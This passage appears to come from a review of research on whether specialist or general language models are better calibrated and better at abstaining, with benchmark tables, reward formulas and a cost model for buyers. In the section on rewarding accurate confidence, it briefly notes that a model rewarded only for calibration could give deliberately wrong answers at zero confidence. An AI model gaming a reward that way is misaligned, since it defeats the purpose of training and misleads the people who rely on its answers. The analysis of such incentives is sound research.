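Llama 3.1's average recall was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human judgements on 88% of a sample. Its instructions included a label showing whether each question called for abstention, which may have biased its judgements towards that label. This could inflate every model's score but is less likely to distort comparisons between models.

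Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found no benefit from model size on questions about medical images either. They tested eight general models from three families and measured confidence by how often 20 sampled answers agreed.

| Model family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Smallest: accuracy / confidence | Middle: accuracy / confidence | Largest: accuracy / confidence |
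|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (2, 8, 32) | 56.2% / 86.0% | 60.5% / 94.3% | 65.1% / 95.4% |
| InternVL3 (2, 8, 38) | 55.4% / 77.4% | 61.8% / 81.1% | 54.9% / 76.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7, 34) | 43.4% / 64.0% | – | 47.2% / 75.1% |

All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, accuracy and confidence each rose by about nine points, so the gap stayed the same. In LLaVA-NeXT, confidence rose by 11 points and accuracy by only four. Byun and colleagues also compared models of neighbouring sizes on each type of question, using a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers. Calibration improved with size in eight of the 15 comparisons and worsened in seven.

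Confidence here is measured as agreement between samples, so the result can't be due to a habit of writing high percentages. The larger LLaVA-NeXT model gave more consistent answers than the smaller one but wasn't much more accurate. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models on text, so this result doesn't refute theirs, but it does show that their finding can't be assumed to hold for the post-trained models that people use.

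### What post-training changes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign that post-training affects calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the base model had an ECE of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training. Both versions had the same size and pretraining, so those factors can't explain the change. GPT-4's post-training also covered many kinds of task, but that breadth evidently did not stop its calibration from getting worse.

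Post-training can also make a model abstain more. *AbstentionBench* tested Tülu 3, a set of models built on Llama 3.1 base models. Its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters: accuracy / abstention recall | 70 billion parameters: accuracy / abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% / 44% | 50% / 49% |
| After learning from sample replies | 65% / 43% | 70% / 57% |
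| After preference training | 74% / 53% | 79% / 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 75% / 51% | 79% / 66% |

Base models abstained less than most of the others. This doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-4 result, because OpenAI measured the probabilities a model gives to answer letters, while *AbstentionBench* measures what a model writes. A base model is trained to continue text, not to tell a user that a question can't be answered. Post-training could therefore teach a model to express doubt while making its probabilities less accurate.

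The benefit also depended on the kind of question. The first stage of post-training made the smaller model abstain much less often on questions that lacked necessary context. The Meta researchers suspect that the sample requests used in that stage included few such questions.

Training a model to reason step by step had a much larger effect. Two comparisons paired a reasoning model with the instruction-tuned model it came from. Average recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1, a mean drop of 24 percentage points. Average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 78% to 81% in the first comparison and from 75% to 80% in the second.

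The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the fields in which reasoning models get most of their training. The researchers made three of the four datasets in these fields by deleting everything before the final question from ordinary exam problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. On these datasets, s1.1 was more accurate than its parent on complete problems but worse at abstaining on incomplete ones. Keeping a specialist within its field would therefore not necessarily avoid the problem.

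The models still expressed more uncertainty in their written reasoning than in their final answers. Some of the damage therefore seems to be to how they express their uncertainty, as it was in the fine-tuned models that Shi and colleagues studied. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, generally made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

The Meta researchers suggest that rewarding correct answers biases models towards definite answers, which fits the argument that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Their figures give only limited support for this explanation. In Tülu, the stage that directly applied such rewards lowered average recall by one or two points. The two large drops occurred in models trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. These models could have learned from those solutions to always reach an answer, even if rewards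 had originally produced that habit in the stronger model.

Strong reasoning does not always come with poor abstention, either. OpenAI's o1 had 80% accuracy and 66% recall, the same recall as Llama 3.3. Without access to a version of o1 from before its reasoning training, we cannot tell whether that training reduced its abstention.

These comparisons also can't separate the effect of narrow subject matter from the effect of the form of the training. Reasoning data is heavy in mathematics and science, and almost all of its problems have an answer. A control could add unanswerable problems from the same fields. If abstention recovered, the cause would be the lack of abstention examples rather than the narrow range of subjects.

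### Broad models that guess at very different rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the AA-Omniscience test that Jackson and colleagues introduced. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Software built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer such as a name or a date. The models have no search tools and are told that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, so the test partly measures how well a model follows that instruction.

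When the test appeared in 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Their hallucination rates were 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which include refusals to answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Haiku therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%. Among open models, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

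The differences were even wider in autumn 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy and guessed on 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis had put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in late October. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The test's net score (right answers minus wrong ones) and its hallucination rate together determine accuracy. With S for the net score and h for the rate, both written as fractions:

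share right = (S + h) ÷ (1 + h)

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was 54, so it got about (0.54 + 0.11) ÷ 1.11, or 59%, right. The table gives similar estimates for three other models. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score are published, and its hallucination rate can be calculated from them. Argon's net score was at most 46, the third-best score, which sets a limit on its accuracy.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
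|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | At most 48% | At most 4% | At least 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

In this group, the models that knew more also guessed more. Fable got about nine more questions in 100 right than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong. Argon's very low rate is less impressive than it looks because the model fully answered fewer than half the questions. MiniCPM5-1B is a more extreme case. Its name suggests about one billion parameters, and it had the lowest hallucination rate of all, 1%, in a September 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, so it would have to decline nearly every question to reach that rate.

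All these leading models are broad, so breadth can't explain why their rates range from 4% to 69%. Breadth could still raise or lower the rate in all of them, but comparing them with each other can't show whether it does. Testing this would require narrow models of similar quality, and the published results include none.

Changes between versions also suggest that breadth doesn't explain honesty about uncertainty. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51%. Accuracy also rose by four points, so the new model didn't reduce its errors simply by declining questions that the old one got right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the same 88% rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was 14 points more accurate than the previous leader, Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI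 reliability benchmark*. Less than a year later, Carbon's rate was 11%.

Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could answer from the test between testing Gemini 3 Pro and Carbon. That should have had little effect on the rate, which excludes questions a model gets right. A change in post-training is the most likely explanation for such large drops, but the two companies' models may have changed in other ways too. For example, GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, which may mean it is larger.

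### Is a general model equally calibrated in every field?

Different models led in different fields when Jackson and colleagues first ran the test. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The score depends on both how much a model knows and how often it guesses, so Grok 4 may have led in health because it knew more rather than guessed less. Artificial Analysis now shows subject results as colours that compare each model with the others in the same subject. The colours help a buyer pick a model for law, but they don't show whether that model guesses more often about law than about medicine.

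In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) measured calibration across fields directly, but only within medicine. They gave six commercial models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they used a second prompt to ask the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Mean ECE |
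|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. ECE varied more between specialties than between models. An average over all of medicine would understate the calibration error that a public health doctor would face.

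Part of the range is probably noise. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 90% confidence on all 100 questions in a specialty, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.024. All six models answered the same questions, so a few ambiguous questions with doubtful official answers would make every model look overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may be part of the problem in social and preventive medicine. They did not control for difficulty, and accuracy was highest on the skin questions and lowest on the preventive medicine questions, so much of the difference in ECE may come from differences in accuracy.

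The same caution applies to their suggestion that larger models assess themselves better. GPT-5 was 2.5 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, and its ECE was 0.028 lower. If both stated the same confidence, the difference in accuracy would account for nearly all of the difference in ECE. GPT-5-nano was four points less accurate than GPT-5-mini but had almost the same ECE, so calibration did not get steadily worse as model size decreased. Comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5-mini is more informative, because they had the same mean accuracy but quite different ECEs. That difference must come from the confidence they stated, which may reflect how each company trained its model to use a scale from 0 to 100.

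Abstention varied even more between kinds of question. In *AbstentionBench*, models had near-perfect recall on a set of questions about unknowable things, such as future events. Recall fell to near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient. The MediQ questions were multiple-choice, and a list of options may encourage a model to pick one, so the difference may not be due to subject alone. Still, a general model that reliably declines to predict the future may answer a medical question without any information about the patient.

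### Does a signal learned in one subject work in another?

Breadth could help if training on many subjects gave a model a general signal of when it is likely to be wrong. That signal would have to work in subjects where nobody had trained or tested it.

Kadavath and colleagues tested something close to this by training models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions partly generalised to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. A developer could therefore use them to rank new questions by risk of error, but could not rely on the predicted probabilities.

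Later work on models' internal activity was less encouraging. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect a model's wrong answers. The probes did well on the kind of data they were trained on but failed to generalise across datasets. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness, each tied to particular skills, rather than one universal signal.

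Neither study isolates the effect of subject matter, since their datasets differ in the type of task, such as recalling a fact or solving a sum, as well as in topic. A probe trained on medical questions might work well on legal questions with the same format, because both mostly require recall. This is consistent with the earlier result that training models to state their confidence in other subjects also helped in law and medicine. If this explanation is right, the variety of tasks in a model's training could matter more for its self-knowledge than the variety of subjects.

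### What a clean test would hold fixed

To test the effect of breadth in pretraining, researchers would train several models with the same design, size and post-training, changing only the range of subjects. The amount of text is harder to control. Suppose a narrow model learns from ten billion tokens of medical text. A broad model trained on ten billion tokens in total would see much less medical text, so it would know less about medicine and might be worse calibrated for that reason alone. A second broad model could learn from the same ten billion medical tokens plus 90 billion on other subjects. If the narrow model was better calibrated on medical questions than the first broad model but no better than the second, the amount of medical text would explain the difference. If it was better calibrated than both, narrowness would be the more likely cause.

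As in any comparison of calibration, researchers would also have to allow for remaining differences in accuracy, measure each kind of confidence separately and repeat the training several times. They would need to give every model the same prompt and the same opportunity to decline to answer.

To test the effect of breadth in post-training, researchers could tune one copy of a base model on medicine and another on many fields, using the same amount of data in the same format. The two datasets would also need the same share of facts the model had already learned in pretraining, and the same share of examples in which the right response is to abstain.

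No published study seems to meet all these conditions. The experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues come closest. In both, models tuned on medicine did slightly better than those tuned on general knowledge, but the datasets differed in more than their range of subjects. The post-training test would take fairly little compute, since those experiments used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The pretraining test would take far more, because each model would have to be trained from scratch.

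## Can a model be specialised and still report its uncertainty well?

A specialised model can report its uncertainty well if its developer corrects its confidence after training or trains it to state accurate confidence. In two experiments, researchers changed only the reward, not the training questions. Models rewarded only for right answers ended up badly calibrated, and adding a reward for accurate confidence made them much better calibrated. The benefit usually shrinks outside the training field. Most of the tests used trivia, maths or news rather than medicine or law.

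### Rescaling confidence after training

The remedy that takes the least computing is temperature scaling, which doesn't change the model's weights. The software divides each option's raw score by a number T, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model gives four options scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0. An option's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of those powers for all four options, so the first option gets 83%. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the first option gets 58%. It still ranks first, so the model's answer doesn't change.

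To choose T, a developer needs questions with known answers. If the model answers medical questions with 83% confidence but gets 58% of them right, T = 2 corrects its overconfidence. But if the same model gets 83% of legal questions right at that confidence, T = 2 makes it underconfident on them by 25 points. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a temperature set on medical questions did even more harm on other subjects.

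A correction can also fail when the questions become easier or harder. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, improved calibration on a harder set, GSMHard. Corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration worse on GSM8K, probably because they lowered confidence too much for easier questions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tested Platt scaling, a similar method that fits two numbers instead of one. A correction fitted on another field occasionally worked better than one fitted on the target field. This happened when the model erred in the same direction in both fields and its error in the target field was too small to learn from.

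Rescaling can't help when the confidence signal gets weaker. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical questions to predict whether a model's answers were right. The probes' AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 on three other styles of writing, with the largest drop on clinical-note style. A hospital could therefore have this problem even if it never asked about another field.

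### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also repair calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) started with four overconfident open models that had been through preference training. They argue that this training pushes a model to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies, and that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions.

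Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the ordinary loss on the letter of the correct answer. Despite the name, it has no separate calibration term, because adding one made little difference. The ordinary loss already penalises confident errors.

The questions came from MedMCQA, the general exam MMLU and the science set OpenBookQA. The table gives ECE on new questions from these sets, then on ARC-Challenge, which the models hadn't trained on.

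| Model | After preference training | With temperature scaling | With CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

CFT had the lowest ECE on familiar question sets for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, it was far better than temperature scaling for two models, about equal for Llama and slightly worse for Vicuna. ARC-Challenge consists of science exam questions much like those in OpenBookQA, so the result is weak evidence about whether calibration would hold in a move from medicine to law. The training set also covered many subjects, so these models weren't specialists.

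The results seem to conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues that training on familiar questions increases overconfidence. The difference may depend on how well calibrated the models were before training. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose badly calibrated models, which had more room to improve, as did some of the general models in the medical comparisons.

A second version of the method also trains the model on the text of the questions. It raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83% on the familiar sets, but the model's ECE there was 0.090, even with a penalty for poor calibration. The penalty is based on the gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of questions that the model answered with similar confidence. Training on the penalty alone gave an ECE near zero but an accuracy of 25%, no better than guessing. Xiao and colleagues argue that above some level of accuracy,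 a model can't be perfectly calibrated, but they leave open how to find that level.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state its confidence in words and numbers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and use this reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.20. Stating 60% earns 0.84 or −0.36, for an average of 0.36. In general, the best confidence to state is the true chance p, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

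The first term is needed because a model rewarded only for calibration could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. The first term would not prevent this if the penalty were logarithmic, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They had removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table also gives averages for six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

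| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE | Other datasets: accuracy / ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 | 0.68 |

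The second and fourth models learned from the same questions, so the breadth of the data can't explain the difference between them. Training for correctness alone made calibration on other datasets worse than in the base model. Adding the confidence term roughly halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still high. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing its ECE on other datasets from 0.46 to 0.39.

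*Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained MedGemma, a medical model, and a general Qwen model to state their confidence in answers about medical images. A penalty kept each model's answers close to those of a frozen copy, much as in the self-distillation method of Kaplan and colleagues. With the penalty, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets changed by less than one point, but without it, accuracy fell by 15 points on one dataset and 11 on another. The best version had an average ECE of 0.123 and an AUROC of 0.624, so its confidence was still a weak guide to which answers were right.

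### Rewarding "I don't know"

Another option is to reward abstention directly. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small general models on MedMCQA. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1 and "I don't know" earned an amount r that they varied. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows this break-even point for each r, along with the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers.

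| Reward for declining | Break-even chance | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / declined | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 65 / 27 / 7 | 45 / 49 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

At −0.5, neither model ever declined. The formula predicts this, because a random guess among four options already has a 25% chance of being right.

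When the reward for declining was 0.3, Qwen's right and wrong answers each fell by 17 points, so about half of its additional refusals were needless. Declining the same number of questions at random would have reduced right answers by about 24 points and wrong answers by only 10, so Qwen had some ability to choose which questions to decline. Granite declined everything and scored 0.3 per question, whereas answering everything would have scored about −0.06. To score higher by answering only some questions, it would have needed to be good at distinguishing those it would get right from those it would get wrong.

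The benefit is less clear at the other settings. With a reward of 0 for declining, the trained Qwen model averaged 0.29 per question, while the untrained one would have averaged 0.38. The test had only about 100 questions, so the difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that training improved the model's judgement at that setting.

On open-ended maths problems, rewarding abstention alone had no effect on Granite. Before this training, the model almost never wrote "I don't know", so there were hardly any abstentions to reinforce. Training it first on examples of abstention fixed this but reduced the share of right answers.

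### Rewarding efficient reasoning

Reasoning models often continue long after they have identified the reason to abstain. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to state that information was missing. The rest could lead them to invent the missing facts. Their reward, called SURE, penalises this excess:

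reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention missing information. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention. A model that mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 20 and then abstains correctly scores 0.625. If it mentions the gap in the same place but stops after eight sentences, it scores 0.81. When no sentence mentions missing information, the penalty is zero.

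The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 points according to the main text, or 14.7% according to the abstract. Their reasoning became 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points, compared with nine points under a simple length penalty.

In another comparison, on one Qwen model, SURE declined 18.4% of answerable questions, while a method that stops the reasoning when a probe predicts that a question is unanswerable declined 33.3%. Without the rate for the untrained model, we can't tell whether SURE increased needless refusals, but a rate of 18.4% would be a substantial drawback in daily use.

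Rewarding correctness alone also improved abstention in these experiments, because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and abstaining on them counted as correct. This supports the idea that reasoning training reduces abstention because it usually lacks unanswerable questions, not because it covers narrow subjects. However, the evidence comes mostly from questions with missing information. A model that has learned to notice when a dosing question omits the patient's body weight may still guess when it doesn't know the dose.

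### Specialist forecasters

The strongest evidence that narrow training need not harm honesty about uncertainty comes from forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, plus 2,000 from a forecasting site. About two-thirds of the answers were names of people or places. The model gave an answer and a probability, and the researchers rewarded it once the outcome was known.

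They compared three rewards on the same questions. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model's stated confidence scored worse than if it had stated 0% every time. The reward used by Damani and colleagues fixed this, but about 40% of the time the model answered "Unknown" and stated almost no confidence. Under that reward, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, so there is little incentive to look for one. The third reward adds a further point for each right answer, which raises that average to 0.11 without changing the best confidence to state. With this reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved.

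The finished model, OpenForecaster8B, was also better calibrated than its parent on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, three general benchmarks that test factual recall and reasoning across subjects. It could not search documents in these tests. An earlier version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* also reports fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA. Training on a single task therefore improved the model's calibration on different tasks.

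Forecasting is a narrow task, but the news articles covered politics, sport, crime and the arts, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained only on cardiology. The model's forecasts became more consistent with one another on most checks, but the probabilities it gave to an event and to its opposite became less consistent.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether calibration carries over:

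- *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a Qwen model on trivia with a reward for accurate confidence. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.16 on trivia but stayed at about 0.33 on maths. AUROC on maths rose from 0.54 to 0.67, so the model became better at ranking its maths answers without becoming better calibrated.
- *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate confidence model on maths, and it remained well calibrated on factual questions.
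- *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no reliable transfer of confidence signals between factual recall, logic and maths.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* still reports the most relevant result for medicine and law, which is that training on general exams, school maths or trivia could improve stated confidence in both fields. A developer adding confidence training to a specialist model may therefore not need graded examples from every field its users might ask about, but would still need to test the model in those fields.

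### Retraining or document search

A developer can also give a general model a document search without changing its weights. This avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do, but leaves any existing overconfidence in place. It also adds a new source of error, because the model has to determine whether the documents answer the question. Some legal research tools, for example, misread real cases.

Most evidence that search helps concerns accuracy. Chandak and colleagues found that retrieving news articles raised accuracy by 9% to 18% in their forecasting experiments, but they didn't separate out the effect on calibration. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) found that research tools improved both accuracy and the Brier score for all 12 models tested. The Brier score partly reflects accuracy, so this doesn't show that the models became better calibrated.

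The HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues comes closer, because every model had documents in its prompt. The documents didn't calibrate the base model, whose ECE was 0.53. The model trained to state accurate confidence reached 0.03, and training taught it to lower its confidence when the relevant paragraphs were missing. Specialist products need the same skill when a search finds nothing useful, so retraining and search can work together.

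*Do Your Own Research* (2026) allows a rough comparison between the effects of training and outside information. Training reduced a forecasting model's calibration error from 0.170 to 0.103 when the model had no search or market prices, and from 0.099 to 0.065 when it was given the market's price for each event. Outside information therefore helped about as much as training did, and the two together worked best. But a market price is already a probability estimate that a model can copy, whereas a clinical guideline or a court ruling doesn't give the probability that the model's answer is right.

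## How should one choose between a specialist and a general system?

A specialist is usually the better choice if it makes clearly fewer costly errors in its own field and either gets few questions from outside that field or reliably declines them. A buyer can check this by estimating the cost of each system's wrong answers and abstentions. Published studies don't seem to give all the figures this requires for any one pair of systems, so the example below uses invented ones.

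### What errors and abstentions cost

Suppose a right answer gets no penalty points, an abstention gets 1 because someone then has to look up the answer, and a wrong answer gets 5. The table shows how two systems do on 100 questions in the specialist's field and 100 outside it.

| System and questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, in its field | 90 | 6 | 4 | 34 |
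| General model, in that field | 82 | 8 | 10 | 50 |
| Specialist, outside its field | 40 | 55 | 5 | 280 |
| General model, outside that field | 65 | 15 | 20 | 95 |

If a share s of the questions falls outside the field, the expected cost per 100 questions is 34 + 246s for the specialist and 50 + 45s for the general model. The two costs are equal when s is about 8%. At 5%, the specialist costs 46 and the general model 52. At 20%, they cost 83 and 59. Per 100 questions, the specialist costs 16 less than the general model inside the field and 185 more outside it, so one question outside the field cancels the saving on nearly 12 inside it.

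The low break-even share depends mostly on the assumption that the specialist answers almost every question outside its field. Because the penalty for a wrong answer is five times that for an abstention, a system should answer only if its chance of being right is above 80%. Outside its field, the specialist is right on only 40 of the 95 questions it answers. If a scope filter made it decline every question there, its total penalty on those questions would fall from 280 to 100, and the break-even share would rise from 8% to 76%.

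Real filters make mistakes. If a filter declined 90% of questions outside the specialist's field and wrongly declined 5% of those within it, the break-even share would be about 36%. A buyer may therefore gain more from a good filter than from a small improvement in the specialist's accuracy.

The size of the penalty for an error has less effect. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 20 instead of 5, the break-even share would fall to 5.5%, and if it were 2, the share would rise to 13%. However, errors outside the field may do more harm than errors inside it. A cardiologist might notice a wrong dose of a heart drug but not a wrong statement about employment law. If the penalty were 10 for errors outside the field and still 5 for the others, the general model would be the better choice once 4% of questions fell outside the field.

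The general model's figures also depend on which model the buyer chooses, since leading general models differ widely in how often they guess.

### A test that a buyer could run

The first step is to collect a few hundred questions that the intended users have asked in their work, such as those they have put to a hospital pharmacist or a law librarian. Logs from an existing AI tool are less suitable because they can bias the comparison towards that kind of tool, as they may have done in the conflicting tests of clinical products. Sorting the questions by field gives an estimate of the share that will fall outside the specialist system's field. With 400 questions, an estimate of 8% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell 3% from 15% but not 7% from 9%.

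The test needs separate groups of questions from inside the field, near its edge and well outside it. The edge may not be where a product's label suggests. In Testoni and Calixto's tests, all ten open models, including the two biomedical ones, got 27% to 35% of speech-language pathology questions right, when guessing would score 25%. A hospital that tested a medical model only on cardiology and neurology would miss this weakness.

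Some of the test questions should be unanswerable. A simple way to make them is to remove a necessary fact from an ordinary question and keep both versions in the test. A system that declines only the incomplete version has detected the missing fact, while one that declines both is just cautious.

*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) compared medical models with general models from the same families, partly with questions about 20 fictional patient records. On ordinary questions about a long record, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B scored 80% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 82%. When the task was to recognise that the record did not contain the information, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 63% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 92%. A test with only answerable questions would have missed this difference. Another medical model,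 JSL-MedMNX-7B, did better than its general counterpart on the same task, so the result doesn't hold for all medical tuning.

The comparison also shows why it is useful to test the specialist's base model. If the company doesn't disclose the base model, the buyer can instead test a strong general model that can search similar documents. If either model does as well as the specialist, the buyer would be paying for the product's documents and interface rather than for any benefit from specialised training, though these may be worth the price.

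The buyer should give each system a prompt that suits it and the same opportunity to decline to answer. Dorfner and colleagues had to reorder their prompt for three older medical models, which otherwise produced incomprehensible text. The buyer should also record confidence with every answer, both as a stated percentage and as agreement between repeated answers. At the costs in the example, the buyer should check how many of the answers given with more than 80% confidence are right. Overall accuracy is not a substitute for this check. On paediatric questions, Testoni and Calixto found that DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model, at about 89%, but that Llama-3.1-70B, at about 85%, was better calibrated.

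Experts who don't know which system wrote each response should then mark it as right, wrong or a refusal. They should count refusals separately from errors, and note whether the stated reason was lack of knowledge or a scope rule. Checking whether another system answered the refused questions correctly would show how many of the refusals were unnecessary.

A small test measures the difference between the two systems much better outside the field than inside it. With 200 questions in the field, the specialist's saving of 16 in the example would have a standard error of about 13, if the two systems' errors are unrelated. The buyer would need about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Outside the field, 50 questions would be enough, because the difference is 185 and its standard error would be about 42. If expert time is limited, the buyer may therefore learn more from a small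 set of questions outside the field than from another hundred inside it.

The buyer should repeat the test after each major update, because past updates have sharply changed how often models guess. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence's answers to those of general models, told Spichak that medicine still lacks a framework for continued evaluation of both kinds of system. Even a good test of answers does not show whether patients do better, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, said in the same article that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improve patients' outcomes.

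### Where specialists have an advantage

Tasks that depend on private or local records are a strong case for specialist training. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Oermann and Chen (2025) trained the Lang1 family of models from scratch on web text and 80 billion tokens of notes from NYU Langone Health. They then fine-tuned the models to predict five things from a patient's notes, such as whether the insurer would refuse to pay. Eric Oermann helped supervise this work and was also the senior researcher on the study in which general models beat two clinical products.

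Without fine-tuning, the best models reached an AUROC of 94% for predicting deaths in hospital, but no more than 72% on the other four tasks. AUROC here measures how well a model's predictions separate patients by outcome, not how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table compares Lang1 with a general Llama model of about the same size, before and after fine-tuning on the task being tested.

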